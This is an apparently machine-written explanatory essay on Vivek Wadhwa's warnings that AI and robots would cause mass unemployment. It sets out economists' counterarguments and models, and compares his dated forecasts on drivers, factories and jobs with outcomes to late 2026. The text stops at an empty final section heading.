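# Vivek Wadhwa's warnings about AI, robotics and technological unemployment

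## How Wadhwa came to expect a jobless future, 2012 to 2014

Vivek Wadhwa is an Indian-American technology entrepreneur, academic and newspaper columnist who warned, from 2014 onward, that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots would take over most human work faster than people could retrain. He was born in Delhi. He led the development of software tools at the bank Credit Suisse First Boston, became chief technology officer of the company that grew out of that project, and founded another company, Relativity Technologies, in 1997. After a heart attack he turned to academic research. The World Economic Forum's profile from those years, *Vivek Wadhwa*, lists posts at Duke, Harvard, Berkeley and Emory and a column in the Washington Post. He was also a vice-president of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley institute whose founders, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis,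 expected technology to end scarcity. Wadhwa continued to share that expectation, but between 2012 and 2014 he lost confidence that ordinary workers would find a place in the resulting economy.

### The textile workers and two fallacies

Technological unemployment occurs when machines take over people's work and those people stay unemployed for longer than it would normally take to find other work. John Maynard Keynes made the phrase famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he described people finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He called this "a temporary phase of maladjustment" on the way to a world so rich that people might share out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks.

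People who fear that technological unemployment will be worse than a temporary phase are usually accused of the Luddite fallacy, the supposed error of concluding that the whole economy will have fewer jobs because a machine has replaced some workers. The name comes from English textile workers. According to National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, bands of them began night raids across Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire in March 1811, breaking into factories to attack the frames that threatened their trades.

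Economists often trace the error to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to be shared out. If that were true, every job a machine took would be gone for good. The standard counterexample is farming, which employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020). Total employment did not fall, because factories and then other industries hired people. However, some workers lack the skills to make such a move, according to the same essay.

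The move took a very long time in textiles, which limits how much that concession covers. In 1806, handloom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers, but by 1820, after the power loom had spread, they earned 25 percent less. These figures come from the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), which summarises research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The weavers' real wages dropped to about a quarter of their peak and kept falling. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, had believed that machinery would help workers, but he changed his mind. In *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think the textile trade was the likely reason.

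So a person can avoid the Luddite fallacy and still expect decades of misery for the people machines displace. Much of the argument about Wadhwa depends on whether he was claiming only this or something stronger.

### Two conversations in 2012

On 24 October 2012 the American broadcaster PBS published an interview with Wadhwa by its economics correspondent, Paul Solman (2012), in *Can You Compete with Baxter?* Baxter was a factory robot that cost about as much as a small car. Solman asked whether Wadhwa was worried about jobs. Wadhwa said he was, and that he did not know where new jobs would come from. But he said every generation had had the same worry, including when people left the farms, when telephone exchanges became automatic, and when the railroad and the automobile arrived. He said better jobs had followed each time, and he predicted "new jobs that we haven't even imagined."

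Solman objected that some 70 percent of Americans do not get a four-year college degree, and wondered whether they were out of the picture. Wadhwa's answer was constant training. He said Americans wrongly believe that education ends at graduation and need to learn to keep their skills current: "That's how we're going to crack unemployment." When Solman despaired of most people doing so, Wadhwa, who called himself an optimist, changed the subject to leisure. He expected 20-hour weeks and plenty of food, water and energy, but also "major upheaval and unrest" if the gains stayed with greedy bankers and politicians.

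Wadhwa based the hopeful half of his argument entirely on the historical record. He gave no reason why the pattern should hold again and had no real reply to Solman about the people who would not retrain.

Wadhwa's doubts were in print within a month. *Ray Kurzweil on the future workforce*, his Washington Post column of November 2012, published an e-mail exchange with Kurzweil from 15 October. The publication dates do not show when his view changed, because he had already written to Kurzweil about his worries when PBS published his optimistic interview. Solman recorded that interview "earlier this year" at a Singularity University event, probably in the spring, since Solman (2012) broadcast *Man vs. Machine*, a report from a California technology conference, on 24 May.

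Wadhwa asked where the jobs of the future would be. Kurzweil replied that nobody could have answered that in 1900 either. A good futurist of that year would have told an audience that a third of them worked in factories and a third on farms, that both shares would fall to 3 percent by 2000, and that more people would nonetheless have jobs, at better pay. Asked what jobs, the futurist would have had to say that "those jobs have not been invented yet." (The farm figure is about right. The factory figure is not: manufacturing still employed roughly one American worker in eight in 2000.)

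Wadhwa objected that earlier societies had decades or even centuries to build the skills and institutions a new technology required, whereas current technologies were advancing exponentially. The internet had transformed commerce, yet the mobile "app economy" had produced only about 500,000 jobs. He doubted that governments would adapt fast enough, that the winners would share, or that a whole population could change its attitude to lifelong learning in a decade, "which is about as much time as we have." He also reported that Curtis Carlson, head of the research company SRI, worried that the AI SRI was building for banks might reduce the total number of jobs.

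Kurzweil answered that the tools for adapting had sped up as well, and that people were getting used to the internet very quickly, including in Africa and Asia. He said the rich would have an incentive to share because they would need customers. He argued that automation always destroys more jobs than it creates if one looks only at its immediate surroundings, and that the Luddites could not see the new work that came from general prosperity and from industries that did not yet exist.

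Each man made a point that the other did not answer. Counting app jobs is the narrow view that Kurzweil warned against, since a technology's effect on employment includes whatever people buy with the money it saves them. But Kurzweil's evidence on speed is weak, because learning to use a phone takes an afternoon, while a truck driver who has to become a technician needs longer, and needs an income in the meantime. Wadhwa ended the column by calling Kurzweil the greatest futurist of the time and wrote, "All I can say is that I hope he is right."

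Like Wadhwa, the writer Martin Ford found Singularity University's outlook too comfortable. In *Will machines make human workers obsolete?* (2012), he had already called Kurzweil's and Diamandis's views unrealistic after seeing them on PBS that spring. There, Kurzweil answered fears of a digital divide by saying that the new technologies would be cheap and widely available, as mobile phones were. This did not address how people would earn a wage, the part of the problem that had begun to bother Wadhwa.

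### The reply to Lawrence Summers

On his website Wadhwa lists his columns on the "jobless future", his phrase for an economy that needs few human workers. The list has nothing between November 2012 and 21 July 2014, so there is no published record of how he moved from his doubts to his conclusion. He wrote the second column because Lawrence Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary, had been changing his own mind.

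Summers (2014), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, a lecture printed that January, recalled learning as a student in the early 1970s that "stupid" people thought automation would abolish work, while smart people knew that more output meant more income and therefore more demand. "I'm not so completely certain now," he said. He had a mechanism to offer. In the textbook account output depends on capital and labour, *Y* = *F*(*K*, *L*), and adding capital raises wages because it makes each worker more productive. Summers supposed instead that some machines can do exactly what workers do:

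*Y* = *F*(*βK*, *L* + *λ*(1 − *β*)*K*)

Here *β* is the share of capital that assists workers. The rest replaces them, with each unit doing the work of *λ* units of labour. As owners shift capital towards replacing workers, effective labour becomes more plentiful and capital that assists workers becomes scarcer. Output rises, wages fall, and a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. Nobody in this model is unemployed, strictly speaking, but Summers thought some kinds of labour might no longer earn a subsistence income.

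In the Wall Street Journal essay that Wadhwa answered, *The Economic Challenge of the Future*, Summers (2014) wrote that producing enough goods would be easy and that the problem would be providing enough good jobs. Fifty years earlier, about 1 in 20 American men aged 25 to 54 had been out of work. He expected the share to be 1 in 6 even after the economy recovered from the recession, and perhaps a quarter a generation later. He thought software would change more of the economy than farm machinery had, and faster. He wrote that economic policy would increasingly have to ensure enough work for everyone who depended on it for "income, purchasing power and dignity."

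Wadhwa (2014) replied two weeks later in *We're heading into a jobless future, no matter what the government does*. He agreed with Summers about the abundance and the shrinking need for workers, but disagreed about what the government could do. This disagreement is a little unfair to Summers, who had described generating work as a challenge and had not promised that anyone would meet it.

Wadhwa's argument begins with machines taking over routine work. Industrial robots could already do the same physical work as people, he wrote, and some cost less to run than an average Chinese worker's salary. Self-driving vehicles would displace taxi, bus and truck drivers, and drones would displace delivery workers. He also expected machines to take over non-routine work in medicine. There was now too much medical data for any human to analyse, so systems such as IBM's Watson would diagnose and prescribe,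 and doctors would provide comfort.

He then granted Kurzweil's point about unforeseeable new jobs ("Kurzweil is right"), but argued that those jobs would surely need more skill and education, because robots could do all the grunt work. As evidence he cited manufacturers who could not find skilled workers for automated American factories, and technology companies with the same complaint. These complaints are weak evidence, because they show that employers want more skilled people than they can get at the wages they offer, which is as much a reason to train workers as a sign that training will fail.

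Wadhwa's argument depends mostly on retraining. "We won't be able to retrain the majority of the workforce fast enough," he wrote, adding that in the industrial revolution the training went to the young rather than to older workers. The history of the weavers partly supports him. Hundreds of thousands of them stayed at their looms as their earnings collapsed, and they outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833. But the MIT Stone Center gives reasons for this that faster training would have done little to change. For the first two decades of the century, the factories did not grow fast enough to employ many weavers, and no other industry was booming. Some weavers also turned down better-paid factory work because the conditions were so bad.

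Finally, Wadhwa thought the government was too slow to help. Policy makers had not worked out how to protect personal data, control cable monopolies or tax Uber and Airbnb, and technology could now upend whole industries in less time than an election cycle. His examples all concern regulation, but a government that is bad at regulating Airbnb can still know how to fund public works or subsidise wages. Wadhwa does not explain in the column why those measures would fail.

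These steps do not by themselves establish Wadhwa's much stronger conclusion, that people had at best another 10 to 15 years in which they would have a role. If the problem is that older workers cannot learn new trades in time, it should fade as they retire and younger people enter the new occupations. That would again be Keynes's temporary phase, however miserable. Wadhwa's conclusion also requires machines to take the new skilled jobs as they appear, and his only support for that is the passage about Watson and the doctors. If that passage is right, faster retraining would not protect anyone for long. The column combines the two arguments, but they need different evidence.

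Within a fortnight, the economics blogger Sandwichman (2014) replied to Wadhwa by name in *Jobless Future or Futureless Jobs?* and disputed his conclusion on different grounds. Sandwichman argued that if machines replace enough people and nothing else changes, wages will fall until people are cheaper to use than machines. The blogger did expect other things to change, mainly because running more machines would burn more fuel. The reasoning about prices is sound and counts against a literally jobless future. But the wage at which a person undercuts a robot may be too low to live on, as Summers had already suggested, and Wadhwa's claim about Chinese salaries implied that some robots had become cheap enough for that to matter.

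### What had changed, and on what evidence

In 2014 Wadhwa still expected new jobs, and even thought the number of jobs in the United States and Europe would rise before it fell, as people built factories and programmed robots. But he no longer believed these jobs would rescue the workers who had lost the old ones. In the PBS interview he had said the country would beat unemployment through constant training. Two years later he thought most of the workforce could not be trained in time. He had already become more pessimistic about government in his e-mails to Kurzweil.

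The rest of his forecast did not change. There would be almost unlimited energy, food and clean water. People would work far fewer hours, now 10 to 20 a week, which he called the only solution he could see. Unrest was still possible. The 2014 column omits the explicit demand, prominent in 2012, that the winners share their gains, but he had not abandoned it. In *We are heading towards a jobless future*, Wadhwa (2016) again made a good outcome depend on managing the change equitably.

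Wadhwa reached this view more than eight years before ChatGPT. He was extrapolating from factory robots, prototype cars, medical sensors and Watson, and from the speed at which start-ups were disrupting hotels and taxis. The 2014 column cites no study and no employment statistics. It includes a joke about a future factory that employs a man to feed a dog and a dog to keep the man away from the equipment. Wadhwa attributes the joke to Carl Bass, chief executive of the software company Autodesk, but CKGSB's *How will the progress of IT and automation change the future* credits it to the management scholar Warren Bennis.

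By 2016 Wadhwa was citing an estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that AI put 47 percent of US employment "at risk", and one from the consultancy McKinsey that technology could automate 45 percent of the activities people are paid to do. He also quoted a Boston Consulting Group forecast that a welding robot would cost under $2 an hour to run by 2025, compared with $25 for an American welder. These figures support his claim that machines could do much existing work, but they do not measure how many new jobs would appear or how quickly people could move into them, which were the points on which he had changed his mind.

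In 2014, experts had no consensus on how AI and robotics would affect jobs that Wadhwa could rely on or oppose. The Pew Research Center's *Key Findings* (2014) reported that technology experts canvassed that year broadly agreed that AI and robotics would spread through daily life by 2025, but were deeply divided over what that would do to jobs. The canvassing was not a representative survey.

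## The 2015 dispute with Marc Andreessen over the Luddite fallacy

Marc Andreessen co-founded the web-browser company Netscape in the 1990s and later became one of Silicon Valley's most prominent investors. Before his dispute with Wadhwa, he wrote a Financial Times column in June 2014 that called the fear that robots will take every job "textbook Luddism" and blamed it on the lump-of-labour fallacy. He sided with economists such as Milton Friedman, who believed that human wants are infinite. EconoSpeak's *Supply Creates Its Own Demon* (2014) quotes the column in order to attack it.

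Wadhwa answered Andreessen in two Washington Post columns, *Sorry, but the jobless future isn't a luddite fallacy* and *We need a new version of capitalism for the jobless future*, which Wadhwa's website dates to 7 and 24 July 2015. This account of Andreessen's argument comes from those columns, so it includes only what Wadhwa chose to present. Andreessen argued that people had predicted the end of work for centuries, but that the world had more jobs than ever after all the inventions they had feared.

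The total number of jobs in the world is a poor measure, because the population has grown too. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, the MIT economist David Autor (2015) offers a better one, the share of Americans in paid work. He finds that this share rose over the twentieth century and that unemployment showed no long-run increase.

Wadhwa accepted the history but did not think it settled the matter. He repeated his earlier arguments about speed, knowledge work and retraining, adding that nobody could retrain a laid-off cab driver to be someone like Andreessen.

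Much of this was decades old. Autor quotes a February 1961 TIME article warning that automation was starting to eliminate office jobs and that the new industries had "comparatively few jobs for the unskilled or semiskilled." So Wadhwa needed a reason to think that 2015 was different from 1961. When Moorthy (2016) asked him what he was relying on, for *'RoboCop is coming'* in Duke's student newspaper, he replied, "Hard data doesn't exist on this subject." He was looking at how fast the technologies were advancing. Judging whether that was enough requires knowing why the jobs came back in the past.

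### How automation destroys and creates jobs

Suppose a cotton mill employs 1,000 people and has no costs except their wages. It gets a free machine that halves the labour needed to make a metre of cloth, and competition forces it to halve the price of its cloth. The number of workers it needs then depends on how much more cloth people buy.

| Sales after the price halves | Workers the mill needs | Customers' spending on cloth (100 before) |
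|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 500 | 50 |
| Up 50 percent | 750 | 75 |
| Doubled | 1,000 | 100 |
| Up 150 percent | 1,250 | 125 |

The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, put this arithmetic into a formula. If *A* is output per worker and *D*(*p*) is the amount people buy at price *p*, employment in the industry is

*L* = *D*(*p*)/*A*

In a competitive market with steady wages, the price falls by about the same percentage as productivity rises. Each 1 percent rise in productivity then changes employment by about *ε* − 1 percent, where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Automation therefore adds jobs to an industry when *ε* is above 1 and removes them when it is below 1.

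Bessen roughly estimates *ε* for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. At the 1810 figure the imaginary mill would grow to about 2,190 workers, and at the 1995 figure it would shrink to about 507. Employment in the real industry also grew and later shrank. Productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills kept hiring. Between 1958 and 2011, production jobs in broad-fabric weaving fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, partly because of imports. Bessen argues that when cloth was expensive, each price cut made some new use affordable, until people had all the clothes and draperies they wanted. He found the same decline in elasticity for steel and cars.

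The mill example makes automation look less harmful to jobs than it often is, because wages are only part of most firms' costs. If wages are half of costs, halving the labour cuts the price by a quarter at most. Sales would have to double in response to that smaller cut to save every job, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.4.

When an industry does shed workers, its customers have money left over. In the second row of the table, they buy 50% more cloth at half the price, so they spend 75 instead of 100. They can spend the other 25 on something else. If that needs as much labour per dollar as cloth did, it employs 250 people, as many as the mill let go, though not necessarily the same people. Autor's example is the car, which ruined the trades that served horses in the 1920s, while motels and fast-food restaurants grew up to serve motorists.

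Most replacement jobs seem to have come from this kind of spending. In *False Alarmism* (2017), Robert Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants more automation, classified changes in American occupations since 1850 by whether technology had probably caused them. They found no decade up to 2010 in which technology directly created more jobs than it eliminated. They think this is to be expected, because a machine that took as many people to build as it replaced would save no money. In the 1960s, janitors, freight and stock movers, maids, and secretaries made up 56 percent of net job creation. The classification depends on the researchers' judgement, but if it is even roughly right, Wadhwa was correct in 2012 that the app economy employed few people, though this did not matter much.

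Automation can also make the remaining human work more valuable. Autor explains this with a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which a product fails if any step in making it fails. If the other steps together succeed half the time, a worker who improves from 80 to 90 percent reliability raises the share of good products from 40 to 45 percent. If machines make every other step perfect, the same improvement raises the share from 80 to 90 percent, so the worker's skill is worth twice as much.

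Bank tellers are the usual example. American banks increased their cash machines from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers and so was cheaper to run, which led banks to open more branches and have the tellers sell loans and credit cards. Autor warns against generalising from this case. Deregulation also encouraged the new branches, and tellers still declined as a share of all workers.

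Finally, people find work in new tasks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat the economy as a set of tasks that either people or machines perform. As *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises their model, demand for labour falls when machines take over tasks and rises with higher productivity and new tasks. Nothing in the model makes these forces balance. Workers' total earnings are national income multiplied by their share of it, so if automation cuts that share from 60 to 54 percent, national income has to rise by about 11 percent to keep those earnings from falling. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces will not produce that much growth, so total earnings will fall unless new tasks make up the difference.

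### What the cab driver could do instead

Many of the new jobs are unlike Andreessen's, contrary to what Wadhwa's remark about the cab driver assumes. A displaced driver in the 1960s could have become a janitor, and Autor shows that low-paid personal services employed a growing share of workers without a college education between 1980 and 2010. Over the same years, skilled blue-collar jobs shrank quickly, and clerical and sales jobs went from growth to decline. So the driver would probably have found work, though not necessarily at the old wage. Autor writes that a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally earn less as automation advances.

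Bessen partly agreed with Wadhwa about skills. In Inquirer Technology's *Tech world debate on robots and jobs heats up* (2017), which quotes both men, Bessen rejected the idea that robots would entirely replace people, but said automation was destroying many low-skill, low-wage jobs and that "the new jobs being created need higher skills."

Wadhwa did not spell out how the threat to knowledge work makes the driver's position worse. If accountants and drivers lose their jobs at the same time, both will look for work in the occupations that remain. Autor notes that an influx of new workers can cancel the gains in an occupation that is doing well. When house prices rose in the United States, so many people became estate agents that the average agent earned no more than before.

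### A million jobs in thirty years or in five

Of Wadhwa's arguments, the one about speed is the most compatible with the economists' account. Suppose a million people of evenly spread ages do a job that is going to disappear. Each year 30,000 of them retire, and employers hire nobody new and lay off the youngest first. Everyone who loses a job needs two years to find and learn another.

| | Jobs vanish over 30 years | Jobs vanish over 5 years |
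|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each year | 33,333 | 200,000 |
| Retirements each year | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Layoffs each year | 3,333 | 170,000 |
| Layoffs in total | 100,000 | 850,000 |
| People out of work at one time | about 6,700 | 340,000 |

If the economy creates a million new jobs on the same timetable, the total number of jobs never falls. Over thirty years, young people who would once have entered the old occupation can take 900,000 of the new jobs. Over five years they can take only 150,000, and the rest have to go to people who have just been doing other work. Hundreds of thousands of people are then out of work while a similar number of jobs are unfilled. Any who never manage to retrain stay unemployed permanently, even though the economy has enough jobs.

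The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. If 3 percent of the remaining workers retire each year, so that retirements fall as the occupation shrinks, layoffs total 535,000 over thirty years and 910,000 over five. Annual layoffs are still about ten times as high in the fast version. Workers also change occupations by choice, which would reduce layoffs in both versions.

Bessen denies that rapid technical change by itself destroys jobs. He argues that it makes employment grow faster if demand is elastic and machines do not replace people completely. He is right about the number of jobs in an industry, and his argument counts against Wadhwa's prediction of a jobless future. But employment growth does not help a driver who cannot do the jobs being added. Bessen himself says that moving people to new occupations "might be highly disruptive" even when total employment stays high.

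Atkinson and Wu challenged the premise that change had become faster. They measured occupational churn, which adds the jobs gained in growing occupations to the jobs lost in shrinking ones. It peaked at over 50 percent of employment in the two decades after 1850 and fell to around 10 percent in the fifteen years before 2015, the lowest level on record. *False Alarmism* referred only to a "Silicon Valley gadfly" and cited a news story that quoted Wadhwa. *Sound The Alarm* (Atkinson and Wu 2017), published a month later, criticised him by name.

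Wadhwa told Moorthy in 2016 that "jobs are being wiped out too fast," but by this measure they were not. The low churn up to 2015 is weaker evidence against his forecast, because it is little guide to how self-driving vehicles would affect jobs afterwards.

A general reply published by HuffPost argued that even a very fast transition would be ordinary. If machines eliminated half of all jobs in two decades, productivity would grow by 3.75 percent a year, which the reply described as only modestly faster than over the previous century. But American productivity has grown by roughly 2 percent a year over the long run, so this would be nearly twice the usual pace.

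In December 2015, Atkinson also offered a bet in The Christian Science Monitor's *How certain are you that robots won’t create as many jobs*. He would pay the first pessimist who accepted $2,500 if American unemployment reached 8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, with an adjustment for recessions. He would have won. The bet was a fair test of mass unemployment, but it was a poor test of whether displaced workers recover, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work and counts a driver as employed even if his pay has halved.

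### When the historical argument fails

Many general replies to automation fears in the 2010s relied on the same history as Andreessen did. Walter Isaacson wrote in *New Luddite Fears Are Misplaced* that if new technologies reduced the total number of jobs, "we would all be out ..." That refutes anyone who thinks technology always reduces employment, but not Wadhwa, who thought it was about to start doing so.

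The blogger Kevin Drum, in Mother Jones' *Yes, the Luddites Were Wrong. But So Was Thomas Malthus*, showed how such an argument from history can go wrong. In 1798 Malthus argued that population growth would always swallow any gain in production, so living standards could not permanently rise. This had been true for all of history up to that point, but it stopped being true after mechanical power arrived. Drum thought machines with human-level intelligence would break with the past in the same way.

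Bessen's work makes it fairly clear how this argument could fail. Of the 271 occupations he looked at in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation. In the others, machines had taken over some tasks and people kept the rest. All the ways in which jobs came back depend on people keeping some of the tasks. If machines replace people completely, Bessen writes, demand no longer affects employment, "because there isn't any demand for humans." He limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, which takes it to 2039 at the latest.

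Atkinson missed this point when he wrote about Wadhwa again in American Compass early in the pandemic. He named Wadhwa among people who supposedly believe that consumption will not keep up with production. He then imagined American household incomes tripling in twenty years and listed what people would buy, from gym memberships and hot tubs to smaller school classes. People would no doubt buy these things, but Wadhwa worried that machines would do the work of supplying them. Unlimited wants do not create jobs for people if machines can satisfy those wants more cheaply.

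Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what would happen in that case. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is computing power, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Because the assumption covers all valuable work, it also covers new tasks, which therefore no longer give people a protected place in the economy.

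People still have jobs in Restrepo's model. Computing power is scarce, so a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. But no employer will pay a person more than the computing needed to do the same work would cost. If $8 of computing can do an hour of bookkeeping, a bookkeeper can earn at most $8 an hour. Output keeps growing as people build more computers, but wages can't rise above this limit, so the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

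Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which growth requires, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and live performance. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most human work will not be automated, but Restrepo says only that much of it "may never be automated." His reason is that so many people are available to do this work that their wages are too low to justify using computers.

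Restrepo also proves that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could withdraw into a zone without AGI, produce as they had before, and earn their old wages. The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, and he says the logic fails if workers also need others. In Summers's 2014 model, for instance, workers who withdrew would have fewer machines to assist them. The result also applies to workers as a whole, so a particular driver could still be much worse off.

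How badly workers fare depends partly on how quickly automation happens. If computing power is the constraint, Restrepo finds, machines take over work gradually and people have time to move between tasks. If invention is the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as someone discovers how, and employment in it drops at once. When the last task that a group of workers can do becomes automatable, their wages fall suddenly to the cost of the computing needed to do it. This gives Wadhwa's argument the mechanism it lacked in 2015, but only if firms adopt new methods as soon as they work. Firms have often been much slower. According to ITIF, Otis developed the self-service elevator in the 1920s, but the number of American elevator operators kept rising until 1950.

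## Wadhwa's job forecasts compared with what happened

Wadhwa put dates on many of the forecasts he made between 2014 and 2017, and several of those dates have passed. In most of the forecasts, he assumed that once a machine could do a job, firms would soon use it everywhere and stop employing people for that job. He predicted what machines would be able to do much more accurately than how many workers they would displace.

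| Claim | Made | Deadline | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars on sale | July 2014 | 2020 | Driverless taxis in about 14 US cities | Missed |
| A role for humans for at most 10 to 15 more years | July 2014 | 2024 to 2029 | Most adults still work | Not yet due |
| US and European jobs rise, then fall | July 2014 | None | They rose; US hiring nearly stopped in 2025 | Partly met |
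| Uber lays off most of its drivers | 2015 | 2025 | 9.4 million drivers and couriers in November 2025 | Missed |
| AI starts on most office work | 2015 | 2025 | AI does many office tasks; few office jobs have gone | Partly met |
| Factories return to the US | 2015 | None | Some new plants, few extra jobs | Partly met |
| China loses most | 2015 | 2021 to 2026, in a 2016 version | Fewer factory workers, but still the largest manufacturer | Missed |
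| Robots load self-driving trucks | June 2017 | June 2022 | Driverless freight began in 2025 | Missed |
| Most jobs likely to disappear | June 2017 | About 2032 | No sign of this in total employment | Not yet due |

Wadhwa's last deadline has moved from 2029 to 2032. In July 2014 he gave humans 10 to 15 more years "at best", which runs out in 2029. In November 2016 he again gave American workers 10 to 15 years, or until 2031 at the latest, without mentioning the extension. In June 2017, in *Why Universal Basic Income and tax breaks won’t save us*, he expected most jobs to disappear over the next 15 years, by 2032.

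He was also unsure how many jobs he meant. In his 2016 interview with Moorthy he first said that robots would be doing basically all human jobs in 2030, and later that 50 to 70 percent would disappear. Even half is a lot. The United States has about 158 million payroll jobs, so 14 million of them would have to vanish every year from now until mid-2032. The recession of 2008 and 2009 cost the country about 8.7 million in roughly two years. (The 2017 forecast allows for new jobs as well, so it could come true without mass unemployment if enough people could do them.)

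### Drivers

Waymo, the self-driving-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened driverless taxis to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. If "commercially available" means a person could pay for a ride, Wadhwa's 2014 forecast was nearly right. But he also had privately owned cars in mind, since he expected mechanics to find work fitting them with self-driving equipment, and nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020.

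The taxis have spread since then. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that the service operates in 14 cities, and Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles, together more than half the fleet, and a few dozen in Denver.

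California's regulator publishes ride counts, which allow a rough estimate of how much human work Waymo's cars replace. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If a full-time driver completes two rides an hour and works 160 hours a month, those rides equal the work of about 4,800 drivers, or a little over two drivers per car. The cars are not very efficient yet, since nearly 48 percent of their miles that quarter had no passenger aboard, and Waymo's remote staff had to help a car about four times per hundred rides.

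Stumpf cites a report that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At the California rate, they would do the work of about 45,000 full-time drivers. Wadhwa counted about 300,000 American taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2016, so a fleet of that size would begin to affect their jobs. It would not affect the three million truck drivers who made up most of his total.

The Uber forecast was clearly wrong. In November 2025, a few months after the deadline, Uber's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) reported 9.4 million drivers and couriers and described a plan to combine human drivers and autonomous vehicles in one marketplace. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber's customers already ride in Waymo's cars.

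A head count can hide displacement here, though, because most Uber drivers are contractors, and the company can have fewer trips to offer them without laying anyone off. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise which found that Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing does not prove that Waymo is the cause, but displacement in such a job would look like this, with the same people on the app getting less work.

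Self-driving trucks are much further behind. In 2017 Wadhwa wrote that in less than five years Amazon's warehouse robots would load self-driving trucks, and drones would take the parcels from local depots to the door. The truck company Aurora did not begin driverless commercial runs between Dallas and Houston until spring 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million heavy-truck drivers on American payrolls in 2014 and about 2.1 million in 2024.

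Wadhwa was right that Amazon would fill its warehouses with robots, and the company announced its millionth in July 2025. But its workforce also grew, from about 340,000 people at the end of 2016 to over 1.5 million at the end of 2024, because it was selling so much more. Some of that growth came from shops that lost business to Amazon, so it is weak evidence about retail jobs as a whole. Wadhwa also expected supermarkets to stop needing cashiers, but they have changed less than he thought. The United States had about 3.4 million cashiers in 2014 and still had about 3.1 million ten years later.

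### Factory workers

Wadhwa argued that if robots do the work, cheap labour no longer gives China an advantage, since "American robots work as hard as Chinese robots." He concluded from this in 2016 that the small amount of manufacturing returning to the West would increase greatly, that China's manufacturing would be "decimated" within five or ten years, and that tens of millions of Chinese workers were about to lose their jobs.

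When the ten years ended in November 2026, China was still the world's largest manufacturer by a wide margin. It is also the largest user of robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2025), in *World Robotics*, counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Wadhwa had noticed the weak point in his argument, that China would keep its advantage as long as the suppliers were there. He wrote that supply chains would "surely shift", but gave no reason why they should do so quickly.

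Wadhwa was more accurate about Chinese jobs. China's economic censuses recorded about 20 million fewer manufacturing workers in 2018 than in 2013, so he was right in 2014 that those jobs were already disappearing. But robots in America did not replace those workers, because production stayed in China.

In the United States, manufacturing employment rose from about 12.2 million in mid-2014 to roughly 12.6 million at the end of 2025. Companies built new plants, especially after 2022, when the federal government began to subsidise chips and batteries heavily. As Wadhwa had foreseen, the factories that came back brought few jobs, though he had not foreseen the subsidies that were partly responsible for their return.

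*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that robots reduce employment. It compares 722 local labour markets in the United States by how much they had specialised in the industries that were adopting robots, using adoption in Europe to screen out purely American causes. From 1990 to 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of local people with jobs by about 0.4 percentage points compared with other places. Robots also make goods cheaper for everyone else, and after allowing for that, the paper estimates a national fall of 0.2 points in the share of people with jobs and 0.42 percent in wages. This comes to about six jobs lost per robot locally and 3.3 nationally.

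That loss is serious for a car-making town but small for the country. If every robot installed in the United States in 2024 added to the stock and eliminated 3.3 jobs, the total would be about 113,000 jobs, less than 0.1 percent of American employment. The direction of the effect may also depend on the country. Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used a similar method for Germany and found that robots reduced factory jobs but that new service jobs offset the loss.

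### Employment as a whole

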